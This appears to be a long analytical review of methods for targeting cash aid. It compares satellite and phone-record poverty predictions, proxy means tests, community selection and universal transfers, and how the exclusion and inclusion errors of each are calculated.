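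The results for Tweedie's correction are puzzling. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud set k to 1 in their experiments, so the final division does nothing. The rest of the published formula moves predictions towards the values where they are most crowded, which should increase shrinkage. The linear correction seems safer because it is clear why it works.

Even the linear correction is designed for averages over many places. Dividing by k also magnifies the random error in each prediction, so corrected predictions vary more than true wealth does. An agency that used the corrected predictions would probably count too many villages below a low cut-off, whereas with the original predictions it would count too few.

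For an allocation system, these methods differ most importantly in where their information comes from. The two corrections that avoid new surveys take k from places that already have data and assume it holds elsewhere. Tempov's difficulty estimating wealth levels in unfamiliar countries suggests that this assumption is risky. A new survey would test it directly, but interviewers cannot enter some districts.

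### Cities and the countryside

Aiken and colleagues tested whether satellite maps work equally well in urban and rural areas. They measured wealth by an asset index in Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, by estimated consumption in India, and by household income in the United States. In each country they trained a model on a random 75% of places, tested it on the other 25%, and repeated this 100 times.

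Nationwide, R² ranged from 0.47 in the Philippines to 0.70 in Colombia. The models were generally worse at ranking only urban or only rural places. The table gives the range across the ten countries. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, and 0 means it is no better than random.

| | Whole country | Urban places only | Rural places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.71 to 0.83 | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.82 |
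| Share of the poorest fifth found | 54% to 71% | 46% to 65% | 38% to 73% |

So even in the best country, a programme for the poorest fifth of places would have missed 29% of them.

Much of the nationwide accuracy seems to come from telling cities and countryside apart. In Indonesia, a model trained only to recognise urban places ranked places by wealth almost as well (0.71) as a model trained on wealth itself (0.78). The gap was wider in Kenya (0.55 and 0.77), so the wealth model there had clearly learned more than the difference between urban and rural places.

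Aiken and colleagues then simulated an aid programme that selects the poorest fifth of places, and calculated what share of the selected places were rural.

| Country | Rural share using survey data | Rural share using satellite map | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −5 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3 |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3 |
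| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −2 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −1 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3 |

These shifts are small compared with the total number of mistakes. In Honduras, fewer than 4% of the places chosen with the map were urban, but at least 29% of the choices were wrong, so most of the mistakes there must have been rural places chosen ahead of poorer ones.

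Aiken and colleagues attribute the shifts to two causes that work in opposite directions. One is shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards the average. The models overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth in all ten countries. An equal pull on every place would not change the ranking, but the random error that comes with it does. Almost all of the poorest places in Honduras are rural, so an error that changes the urban-rural balance among those chosen for aid will nearly always replace a rural place with an urban one. When Aiken and colleagues added random noise to the true wealth figures, aid moved away from rural areas in most countries, often by more than it did with the satellite map.

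The other cause is reliance on the link between cities and wealth. A model that has mainly learned that built-up places are rich will miss poor neighbourhoods in cities. This probably explains the results in the Philippines and the United States, where random noise moved aid in the opposite direction to the satellite map. But the link between cities and wealth is also fairly weak in India and Mexico, and aid there moved away from rural areas. The two causes plausibly explain the pattern, but an agency could not use them to predict which way aid would shift in a new country.

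The study also tested two corrections. *Mean recalibration* shifts all urban predictions by one amount and all rural predictions by another, so that each group's average matches the survey data. *Threshold recalibration* sets a separate cut-off for each group, so that rural places get the same share of aid as they would if it were allocated using the survey data.

When every place had an official urban or rural label, threshold recalibration brought the rural share close to the correct level in all ten countries. This was almost guaranteed because the training and test places came from the same random draw, but a region without surveys might have a different balance of urban and rural poverty. Mean recalibration helped in many countries, but it increased the rural share everywhere, which worsened the results in the Philippines and the United States and selected too many rural places in Mexico.

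Neither repair reliably helped when Aiken and colleagues used urban and rural labels that a model had predicted from the satellite pictures. The predicted labels probably repeat the mistakes in the wealth predictions. If a poor village has a lot of large buildings, the model may overestimate its wealth and also label it urban. Mean recalibration will then raise its predicted wealth further. An agency therefore needs an independent record of which places are urban, but official records often omit new settlements.

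Both repairs can correct the balance between city and countryside, but even with perfect labels, neither changes the order of places within the urban or rural group. A programme that puts the wrong rural villages first would still do so after either repair.

### Checks against censuses and consumption data

Most accuracy figures come from comparing predictions with survey clusters. A sample of 20 to 30 households gives only a rough estimate of a village's wealth, so even a perfect model would seem to make mistakes. *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez) questions the usual way of validating these maps for this reason. Censuses are a better check because they cover nearly everyone.

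Zheng and colleagues tested Tempov against two full censuses each from Malawi and Mozambique. R² was 0.85 to 0.87 in Malawi and 0.73 to 0.74 in Mozambique. These values are high, but the model had also trained on census data from across each country, far more than any survey would provide.

Tempov was less accurate at detecting change. Its R² for the change in wealth over a decade was 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique with full census data from both years, but about 0.3 in both countries with only 5% of the data from the earlier year. This matters for humanitarian aid, which often goes to people who have recently lost their income. A failed harvest can leave a family hungry long before their house looks different in satellite images.

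Censuses rarely measure consumption, so poverty estimates are harder to check than wealth estimates. Merfeld and Newhouse (2023) compared several statistical methods against full census data, and could test wealth in four countries but poverty in only one. *How Accurate Is a Poverty Map Based on Remote Sensing Data?*, by van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues, compares two poverty maps of Malawi made from the same consumption survey, one using census data to fill the gaps and the other using satellite data. The maps showed the same broad geography of poverty but differed markedly in some places. The satellite map was more dependable for comparing groups of areas than for any single small area.

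The most discouraging result also comes from Malawi, where Gualavisi and Newhouse, in *Integrating Survey and Geospatial Data to Identify the Poor and Vulnerable*, tried to rank about 4,500 villages in ten poor districts by consumption. They tested Meta's global wealth index, proxy means test scores, and predictions from a standard household survey combined with satellite and other map data. The rank correlations with village consumption were between −0.02 and 0.2, which is almost useless for choosing villages. When they trained a model on registry data from 450 villages in the same districts, the correlation rose to 0.75. That figure is probably too high, because both the training data and the benchmark were consumption estimates based on proxies. Still, the difference is so large that some local data seem to help much more than a better satellite model would.

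Measuring poverty by possessions rather than consumption adds a further error. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found that a model using only satellite data identified 69% of the 25 poorest divisions, as measured by the census asset index. But the asset index identified only 17 of the 25 divisions that were poorest by consumption. They did not compare the model with consumption, so it is unknown how many of those 25 it would find. A model that scores well on assets may therefore not suit an agency whose goal concerns consumption or hunger.

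### What R² means for an objective

R² compares a model's errors with how much wealth varies among the places tested, so the same errors can produce very different scores. Suppose predictions are typically off by 10 points everywhere in a country. Across the whole country, where wealth has a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 1 − 10²/20², or 0.75. Among rural places alone, where the standard deviation is 12 points, R² is 1 − 10²/12², or 0.31. This smaller variation in wealth probably explains part of the drop in accuracy within cities and within the countryside, and part of the failure in Malawi's poor districts. An agency that works only in poor rural areas should expect an R² closer to the lower figure.

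A model with a high R² can also make large errors for individual places. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reached an R² of 0.75 on roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, which matches the best earlier work. It also calculated a range for each neighbourhood that should contain its true wealth 90% of the time. The median range was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point scale. Centred on the average neighbourhood, a range that wide runs from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator.

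Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues also used the predictions to classify neighbourhoods by a poverty line at 20 points. The model put 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. By leaving doubtful cases unclassified, the researchers could hold both error rates to 5% and still classify 69% of neighbourhoods, while the other 31% would need a survey. The 5% limit only holds if the surveyed neighbourhoods used to set the ranges are similar to the ones where the agency works. An agency can't tell how wrong the map might be in a new region without local data, so the researchers recommend a small, recent survey in each one.

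The most useful accuracy figure depends on the objective. If a system selects the poorest fifth of districts, its designers need to know what share of the true poorest fifth is also in the map's poorest fifth. Shrinking every prediction toward the mean by the same proportion does no harm here, because the ranking stays the same. If the system uses a fixed poverty line or pays according to shortfalls, designers also need to know whether the predicted levels are right, which a squared correlation does not measure. In both cases, they should ask for results from whole regions that the model did not train on, with urban and rural places shown separately. They cannot calculate a programme's exclusion error from a single national R².

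## Exclusion and inclusion errors in cash-transfer programmes

An analyst needs to know which households are poor and which ones a programme selected to calculate its errors. Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 300 of them poor, and a cash programme has 300 places. If the programme selects 165 poor households, the other 135 places go to households that aren't poor.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
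|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 165 | 135 | 300 |
| Not poor | 135 | 565 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error is the share of poor households that the programme missed, 135 out of 300, or 45%. The inclusion error is the share of selected households that aren't poor, which is also 135 out of 300. The two match because there are as many places as poor households, so each poor household missed leaves a place for one that isn't poor. Selecting 300 households at random would reach about 90 poor households and make both errors about 70%.

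If a budget cut then leaves only 100 places, and 70 of them go to poor households, the inclusion error falls to 30%. The exclusion error rises to 77%, although selection is more accurate, because 230 of the 300 poor households get nothing. Even perfect selection would miss 200 poor households, or 67%, because the budget covers only 100.

In general, if there are N poor households and K places, with K no larger than N:

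Exclusion error = (1 − K/N) + (K/N) × inclusion error

The budget determines the first term, and no model can reduce it. The second comes from ranking households wrongly. In the example, the terms are 67% and 10%, so a better model could lower the exclusion error by at most 10 percentage points, while adding 100 places in the programme could lower it by up to 33 points.

### How programmes choose households

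*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared the two most common targeting methods in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods, with the government running the programme.

For the proxy means test, government analysts used existing surveys that recorded both consumption and 49 items an interviewer can easily check, such as wall material, motorbikes and the education of the household head. They used regression to estimate how much each item raised or lowered predicted consumption, with a separate formula for each district. Interviewers then went door to door and recorded the 49 items for every household. A computer calculated each household's predicted consumption, and the households with the lowest predictions received the available places.

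This method can miss a sudden loss of income. A much simpler formula might start at $60 a month per person, subtract $5 for each child and $10 for a thatched roof, and add $20 for a motorbike. A family with three children, a thatched roof and no motorbike would score $35, and would still score $35 if the father fell ill and stopped earning. On average, the real Indonesian formulas explained only 48% of the variation in consumption.

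Governments usually keep the formula's weights secret so that people don't hide assets, such as motorbikes, to qualify. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) reports that as the formula became known in Colombia, a suspicious number of households began to score just below the cut-off. But secrecy also prevents rejected families from checking whether officials applied the formula correctly.

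For community selection, a facilitator called a neighbourhood meeting, which 45% of households attended on average. The facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the richest households and the other for the poorest, and drew cards with the households' names in random order. The villagers said whether each household was better or worse off than those already on the string. Ranking about 54 households took 1.7 hours on average. The facilitator learned how many places the neighbourhood had only after the ranking was finished, and the poorest households on the string got them.

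Alatas and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which villagers ranked everyone and interviewers then applied the proxy means test to the poorest on the list. The interviewers visited one and a half times as many households as the programme had places.

### How accurate the two methods are

*A poor means test* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) compared versions of the proxy means test using data from nine African countries. The standard version was fairly good at excluding people who weren't poor, but it also excluded many who were. Shrinkage of predictions towards the average would produce this pattern if eligibility depends on a fixed poverty line well below that average. Versions designed around poor households generally did better. One used quantile regression, which can predict a low value of consumption among similar households instead of the average, and so puts more of them below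 the line.

In the Indonesian experiment, Alatas and colleagues surveyed the consumption of 5,753 households just before the selection and counted them as poor if they lived on less than about $2 a day. They then compared the survey with the lists of recipients.

The proxy means test misclassified 30% of households. Community selection and the hybrid each had error rates about three percentage points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Most of the additional errors involved households close to the poverty line. The proxy means test missed 48% of the poorest half of the poor, and community selection did no worse.

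The difference between the methods was too small to affect poverty much. In a simulation with payments of about $10 a month, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the proxy means test and to 32.0% with community selection. Villagers much preferred the community meetings and made 60% fewer complaints after them. The meetings also cost less to run, at $65 per neighbourhood compared with $146 for the proxy means test.

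Some of the "errors" in the meetings were disagreements about what poverty is. Villagers ranked widows as poorer than their consumption suggested, apparently because they were thinking about who could earn a living. Alatas and colleagues found no sign that local leaders steered the money to relatives, even where only leaders attended the meeting. But the payment was a single transfer of $3, and leaders might be more tempted to divert a year's income. Tiredness did affect accuracy, as villagers ranked the first households more accurately than the proxy means test did and the last ones less accurately.

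Community selection has a bigger drawback for a system that has to choose between places as well as people. People at a meeting can establish that one family is poorer than its neighbour, but they can't compare it with a family in the next district. The government fixed the number of beneficiaries in each neighbourhood beforehand. If the proxy means test had been used to select families across neighbourhoods, its lead over community selection would have doubled to six points.

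### The dispute over targeted and universal transfers

Because every targeting method misses so many poor people, some economists and campaigners argue for paying everyone. Suppose the programme in the example at the start of this section has a budget of $30,000. It can pay $100 each to 300 households or $30 each to all 1,000. Targeting 300 households gives poor households $16,500 in total, but 135 of them get nothing. Paying all 1,000 gives every poor household something, but together they receive only $9,000.

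Hanna and Olken simulated this choice using surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted a proxy means test to half of each survey and applied it to the other half. The target group was the poorest 33% of households in Indonesia and the poorest 28% in Peru. To include 80% of this group, the programme also had to pay between 22% and 31% of the households outside it.

They then fixed the budget and looked for the cut-off that gave the highest total welfare, using a formula in which an extra dollar is worth about eight times as much to someone with half the consumption. The best programmes covered only 19% of people in Indonesia and 18% in Peru. They excluded 58% and 52% of the target groups, but even perfect selection would have excluded about 42% and 36% because there were so few places. So an objective that gives heavy weight to the poorest people can favour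 a programme with a very high exclusion error. The simulation assumes that the government has current data on every household and that everyone eligible collects the money.

*Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) used 25 national household surveys to see who was actually receiving money from 42 schemes. Among the 29 schemes that covered less than a quarter of their category, such as households with children, exclusion errors ranged from 44% for Brazil's Bolsa Família to 97% for a public works programme in Rwanda. Only six reached more than half of the people they were meant for. Kidd and Athias call the results for targeted schemes a "mass failure". Four universal schemes, including a child benefit in Mongolia and a pension in Georgia, missed 8% or less.

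Across the 42 schemes, those with wider coverage tended to have lower exclusion errors, but part of this relationship results from how the errors were calculated. If a scheme reached 14% of households, Kidd and Athias treated the poorest 14% as its intended recipients. Random selection would then miss 86% of the intended recipients, compared with 16% for a scheme that reached 84% of households. The last two columns of the table compare the published errors with those expected from random selection.

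| Scheme | Coverage of category | Exclusion error | Error if random | Share of random error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7% | 96% | 93% | None |
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | 14% | 44% | 86% | 49% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net | 20% | 70% | 80% | 13% |
| Uruguay, Asignaciones Familiares | 45% | 29% | 55% | 47% |
| South Africa, Child Support Grant | 71% | 13% | 29% | 55% |
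| South Africa, Old Age Grant | 84% | 8% | 16% | 50% |

By this measure, the programmes in Brazil, Uruguay and South Africa sort people about equally well, though their exclusion errors range from 8% to 44%. South Africa's grants miss fewer poor people mainly because they go to far more people. The evidence against targeting is stronger in Guatemala and Kenya, where selection achieved little or nothing.

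The World Bank has long promoted proxy means tests. According to Kidd and Athias, it joined the International Monetary Fund and the Asian Development Bank in threatening to withhold loans from Mongolia unless the government applied one to its universal child benefit. The Bank's reassessment, *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), describes exclusion and inclusion errors as "rather blunt measures" because they leave out how much money reaches poor people. In one of its examples, $12 of every $30 goes to the poor, which lifts nobody over the poverty line but shrinks the poverty gap by 30%.

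The two sides have moved closer in some respects. In a post about the book, the World Bank admits that targeting errors "can be significant" and that no single method suits every situation, but maintains that it is right to help the neediest first when money is short. Its summary of the findings calls targeted and universal programmes complementary. But Development Pathways, the organisation behind *Hit and Miss*, mocked the book as dystopian science fiction in its *Book Review* (2022).

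Several of the contradictions disappear once the definitions are clear. The World Bank reported that 70% of recipients of an Indonesian family benefit were in the poorest 40% of the population. Another study found that the same programme excluded 93% of its target group, the poorest 5%. Both can be true because many recipients were poor but not among the poorest 5%. Inclusion errors also depend on the denominator. Alatas and colleagues report an inclusion error of 18% for the proxy means test, which is the share of non-poor households that received the money. Non-poor households made up about 41% of recipients. Hanna and Olken use the same definition, so their inclusion errors look low too. A universal child benefit has no inclusion error if it is meant for all children, but a very large one if it is meant only for poor children.

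Other disagreements are about facts. Kidd and Athias judged programmes using surveys often conducted years after households were selected. Pakistan's main proxy survey took place in 2009, but the data used to judge its cash programme are from 2015. Some of the programme's 73% exclusion error therefore probably reflects families whose circumstances had changed. Kidd and Athias would answer that this is the problem, because incomes change too fast for any list of "the poor" to stay accurate. Hanna and Olken accept that old data make the real errors larger than their simulated ones.

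The cost of targeting seems less important than either side suggests. Hanna and Olken put it at 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. Kidd and Athias give a much higher figure of $100 million for a later Indonesian survey, but spread over three years, that is still under 2% of the budget in the simulation.

The most important question is whether the budget is fixed. Hanna and Olken assume it is, but acknowledge that voters may support a bigger programme if more of them benefit. Kidd and Athias argue that governments should spend more. A government that collects its own taxes can sometimes do that, but an aid agency whose appeal is half funded usually can't. This makes the case for choosing the neediest first stronger in humanitarian work.

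In some places, an agency may not need to choose between households. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net operates in four counties where almost everyone lives in extreme poverty, which helps explain why its selection did little better than chance. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) cites a similar result from nine programmes in the Sahel, where neither proxy tests nor communities were very effective at selecting households in uniformly poor areas. If the budget allows, paying everyone in such a place loses little accuracy and avoids leaving out one destitute family while paying another.

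### Errors of registration and take-up

Kidd and Athias distinguish design errors, which come from the formula, from implementation errors, which arise when officials register people. In the Indonesian experiment, interviewers visited every household in the proxy-test neighbourhoods, so registration can't explain why the programme missed 52% of the poor. These errors came mainly from the formula and the limited number of places, with some from noise in the consumption survey.

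National programmes rarely visit every household. The proxy survey reached 85% of households in Pakistan but only 40% in Indonesia, and many countries' registries cover even less. Suppose that only 220 of the 300 poor households in the example are in the registry. If the formula selects 165 of them and 150 collect the money, half of the poor households receive nothing.

| Stage | Poor households remaining | Share lost at this stage |
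|---|---|---|
| All poor households | 300 | |
| In the registry | 220 | 27% |
| Selected by the formula | 165 | 25% |
| Collected the money | 150 | 9% |

An analyst who looks only at the registry will report an exclusion error of 25%. The true figure is 45%, and half of all poor households receive nothing. Better record-keeping within the programme won't reveal the 80 households that never entered the registry, so finding them requires an independent survey.

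Verme (2025) observes in *Predicting Poverty* that research on proxy means tests rarely discusses missing data and implicitly assumes that applicants are a random draw from the population the model was built on. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray reduced the exclusion error from 28% to 20% on Indonesian survey data by fitting separate models to groups of neighbouring districts. If only 220 of 300 poor households were registered, the same improvement would lower the exclusion error among all poor households from 47% to 41%. Registering everyone and keeping the old formula would lower it to 28%.

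Requiring people to apply can improve or worsen targeting. In a second Indonesian trial, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues compared home visits with a system in which families had to apply in person before taking the same proxy means test. The applicants selected were about 20% poorer than the people selected through home visits, and the system cost less to run. Applying took around three hours, for a benefit of about $150 a year. Better-off families mostly expected to fail the test and did not apply. Hanna and Olken add that an application office reaches very poor people whom interviewers would have overlooked, but a complicated form can deter those who struggle to read.

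Universal schemes avoid formula errors but still have to register people and pay them. Bolivia's universal pension and school stipend each missed 8% of eligible people, perhaps because some lacked documents or didn't know about the schemes. Delivery can also fail after people are selected. In Indonesia, households eligible for subsidised rice received 26% more of it when the government mailed them identification cards than similar households did in villages where only the village head had the list.

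### What it means to price the two errors

A designer who considers it worse to miss a poor family than to pay a better-off one can write this into the objective. Let a be the cost of missing a poor household and b the cost of selecting one that isn't poor. If t of the K places go to poor households, the total cost is:

a(N − t) + b(K − t) = aN + bK − (a + b)t

When the number of places is fixed, only t can change. Selecting as many poor households as possible minimises the weighted error whatever a and b are, so weighting exclusion errors ten times as heavily as inclusion errors would not change which households are selected.

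The weights given to exclusion errors (a) and inclusion errors (b) matter when the system also decides how many households to serve. If a household has probability p of being poor, leaving it out has an expected loss of ap and selecting it has an expected loss of b(1 − p). Selecting it is better when p is greater than b/(a + b). With equal weights, this threshold is 50%. If missing a poor household is four times as bad as including one that isn't poor, the threshold falls to 20% and the programme serves more households.

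Under a fixed budget, a bigger programme means smaller payments, so the objective also needs a term for how much each household gets. The penalty b for inclusion errors should reflect what the money could have done for someone else, since a payment to a family just above the poverty line still does some good. Using a single penalty a for all exclusion errors is also a problem, because it treats missing a family just below the line the same as missing a destitute one.

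The objective must also count errors outside the registry. Including the 80 poor families there adds 80a to the total. This doesn't change the order of the registered households, but it lets a designer comparing a better formula with a registration drive see how much the drive could achieve.

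## Choosing recipients from mobile phone records

Registering a household costs about $10 on average, and building a registry takes months, so a government without one when an emergency begins needs another way to choose recipients. In April 2020, Togo had no social registry, and its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth. But its two phone companies held records on millions of people. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers used those records to help the government decide who would receive cash. Their method missed about half of the poorest phone users, fewer than most of the alternatives available at the time. It could not rank people without phones.

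### How a model learns poverty from phone use

For each call, phone companies log the time, the length, the two numbers and the tower that carried it. They also log texts, top-ups, mobile data use and payments made by phone. The logs don't include what people said.

Interviewers first survey a sample of subscribers about what they own or consume, and ask permission to link the answers to their phone records. Software then turns each person's records into features, such as the share of calls made at night, the number of different contacts and the distance travelled between towers. The Togo team used roughly 1,000 of these. A model, usually gradient boosting, learns which combinations of features are associated with poverty. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The model can then score every subscriber, including the millions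 whom nobody interviewed, and the programme pays those with the lowest scores until its budget is spent.

This method is a proxy means test that uses phone records instead of possessions such as roofs and motorbikes. Each feature of phone use is a weak predictor of poverty by itself. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) found that the most informative of 1,578 features in Bangladesh, the average size of a top-up, had a correlation of only 0.19 with consumption.

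Phone records also predict some kinds of need much better than others. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues ran the same procedure in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo.

| What the model predicted | Correlation with survey answers, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
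| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

The best correlation for food security was only 0.17, which means the predictions account for about 3% of the variation. An agency whose stated goal is to relieve hunger should therefore not assume that a phone score will identify hungry people. As with satellite maps, accuracy fell when the models ranked only rural or only urban people. The first 1,000 to 2,000 interviews produced most of the accuracy, although more interviews continued to improve it.

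### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo's government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language) a month after the country's first COVID-19 cases. People registered by dialling in from any basic phone and received payments on the same phone. The first phase paid informal workers around Lomé, the capital, who were identified by their occupations in the voter register. About 510,000 people received payments, with women getting $22.50 a month and men $20.

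Most of Togo's poorest people live in the countryside, so the government then worked with GiveDirectly on a rural phase. The phase aimed to send money to the poorest areas and to put the poorest mobile subscribers in those areas first. The second aim already leaves out people without phones.

For the geographic stage, the researchers took satellite-based estimates of wealth in squares 2.4 kilometres across and averaged them within each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. The government opened the programme to the 100 cantons with the lowest averages. The model behind the estimates was trained on surveys from neighbouring countries, and its canton averages had a correlation of 0.57 with average consumption in a Togolese survey. Some very poor cantons were therefore probably left off the list, and the phone stage could not add them.

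For the phone stage, interviewers from the national statistics office called people who seemed to live in those cantons and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. Measuring consumption by phone takes too long, so the researchers used a proxy means test with 12 variables as the ground truth. They trained a model on the results and used it to score all 5.8 million active subscribers. The budget covered 29% of the people who registered in the eligible cantons.

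To compare methods, Aiken and colleagues counted the poorest 29% of phone users as poor, which makes the exclusion and inclusion errors equal. They tested the rural programme on data from the phone interviews, and a hypothetical national programme on consumption data collected in person from 4,171 households. The table gives the exclusion errors.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
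|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (40 larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | Not tested | 37% |
| Random selection | 70% | 71% |

The paper's summary gives relative changes, which are easy to mistake for percentage points. It reports that the phone method cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21% compared with geographic methods. The 21% is a fall from 67% to 53% (14 percentage points) in the rural programme, and the 4% is a fall from 52% to 50% (2 points) in the national simulation. The summary also reports errors 9 to 35% higher than under methods that need a registry. In the national simulation, this is 4 points more than the asset index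 and 13 points more than the proxy means test.

The case for phone records was therefore strong in the rural programme but weak nationwide, where paying farm workers would have done slightly better. The researchers suggest that phone records help most where people are fairly alike in things such as where they live, as in the 100 poorest cantons.

The method probably missed more than 53% of the poorest people by consumption, because that figure counts errors against a proxy means test, which itself only predicts consumption. The test explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built for rural areas explained only 17% of the variation in those areas. About 76% of the people interviewed were below a poverty line of $1.90 a day, so with this budget even a perfect ranking would have missed 62% of those below the line.

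The researchers also tested whether the phone score was fair across gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. For each group, they compared the percentage selected with the percentage who were among the poorest 29%. If 35% of widows were that poor but the score selected only 30% of widows, for instance, widows would be 5 percentage points short of their share. No method gave every group exactly its share, and the geographic methods produced the largest gaps. The phone score did not wrongly exclude women more often than men.

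But the fairness test included only people with a recently active phone number. In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone in 2018 and 2019, so a score can be fair to the women it ranks and still omit most rural women.

### Where people drop out

A poor person in an eligible canton had to get through several steps before receiving any money.

| Step | Share who got through |
|---|---|
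| Be registered to vote | 83% to 98% of adults |
| Have a phone | 50% of rural adults, 77% of rural households |
| Have used the SIM card recently | 72% to 97% of registrants |
| Try to register | 35% to 46% of eligible voters |
| Complete the registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Be selected by the phone score | 47% of the poorest 29% of phone users |

Multiplying these shares would give the wrong answer, because the same people often fail at more than one step. The phone interviews allow a better estimate for people who already had an active phone. Among the poorest 29% of them, 60% tried to register, 47% succeeded, and 29% both succeeded and had a low enough score. More than half of these people missed out because they did not register, and another 18% because their score was too high. Even perfect scoring could have reached only the 47% who registered. Radio advertising and help with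 the form may have helped more than a better model.

Registration improved targeting in one way, because the people who tried to register were poorer on average than those who did not. But the form required some reading, and a typical registration took four attempts.

People who shared a phone could still register, because several SIM cards could register from one handset if each belonged to a different voter. But a new or rarely used card has no history to score. About 27% of registrations came from cards with no outgoing call or text in the previous months. The researchers suspect that many people had bought a card to register or had used a spare. People who live out of range of a tower have the same problem, even if they own a phone. A shared phone also combines several people's habits in one record, so the score may describe whoever makes the most calls.

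Asking for consent can also exclude people. In Togo, the researchers obtained consent from the people they interviewed, then scored all subscribers using records with phone numbers replaced by codes. In Bangladesh, they asked each household before obtaining its records. About 2% of households refused or gave no number, and another 4% gave a number for which the companies had no records. The accuracy tests ranked all of these households last for aid, as if they were the richest in the district, including any that refused for privacy reasons.

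### What happens to households without phones

The clearest evidence comes from Afghanistan. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) studied a programme for "ultra-poor" households in 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province. Villagers ranked their neighbours, and staff then visited the poorest to check for signs of hardship, such as children working for pay or having no adult man with an income. The researchers treated the programme's decisions as the ground truth and tested how well other methods would have reproduced them.

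The sample was the 535 households that could be matched to one phone company's records, and 27% of them were ultra-poor. When each method selected the same number of households, the phone method found 42% of the ultra-poor, an asset index found 49%, and a full consumption survey found 45%. Phone records did nearly as well as the surveys, but all three methods missed more than half of the ultra-poor, partly because the programme's definition of hardship was not the same as low consumption.

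The researchers then added 472 households without phones and weighted the sample so that 84% of households had a phone. The results depended heavily on where the households without phones went in the queue. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranks a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random other household. Guessing scores 0.5. With phoneless households first, the phone method scored 0.68, compared with 0.72 for assets and 0.70 for consumption. With phoneless households last, it was only slightly better than guessing. Only 72% of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88% of the others, so putting phoneless households last excluded many of the ultra-poor households the programme was for.

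In a hypothetical population of 1,000 households, 300 are poor and 150 have no phone. If 60% of the phoneless households are poor, they include 90 of the 300 poor households, and the other 210 are subscribers. A programme with 210 places that gives half to poor subscribers and half to other subscribers reaches 105 poor households. Its exclusion error, the share of poor households it misses, is 50% when measured only among subscribers (105 of 210) and 65% when measured across the whole population (195 of 300).

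In general, let s be the share of poor households that have no phone and e the exclusion error among subscribers:

Exclusion error for everyone = s + (1 − s)e

The next table applies this to different poverty rates among the 150 phoneless households, with one place for each poor subscriber.

| Poverty rate without phones | Share of the poor without phones (s) | Error if the score misses half | Error if the score is perfect |
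|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, same as everyone | 15% | 57.5% | 15% |
| 45% | 22.5% | 61% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 65% | 30% |

The last row is realistic for very poor places, since s was 28% in the Afghan villages. In Togo, households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, about a third less than the $2.56 consumed by households that gave one.

Putting phoneless households first would help in the 60% case. They would take 150 of the 210 places, and 90 of those would go to poor households. If half of the remaining 60 places also went to poor households, the programme would reach 120 poor households instead of 105. But if phoneless households were no poorer than average, it would reach only 75. In the Bangladesh study, the 4% of households without phones consumed slightly more than the rest, so putting them first would have gained nothing. An agency therefore needs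 to survey some people without phones before deciding how to rank them. It must also expect some people to hide their phones if not having one gives them priority.

### Phone records compared with interviews and village meetings

The Bangladesh study is the first direct comparison of phone records, a proxy means test and community selection. It took place in 2023 in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, where GiveDirectly was about to give roughly $300 each to 22,000 households. Interviewers listed about 106,000 households and measured the consumption of 5,006. All four phone companies supplied data, and villagers in 180 neighbourhoods ranked one another at meetings. Aiken and colleagues then tested how well each method identified the poorest 21%.

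| Method | Exclusion error | Rank correlation with consumption | Cost of screening one more household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | 0.65 | $1.25 |
| Phone records | 68% | 0.23 | Almost nothing |
| Community selection | 74% | 0.15 | $2.33 |
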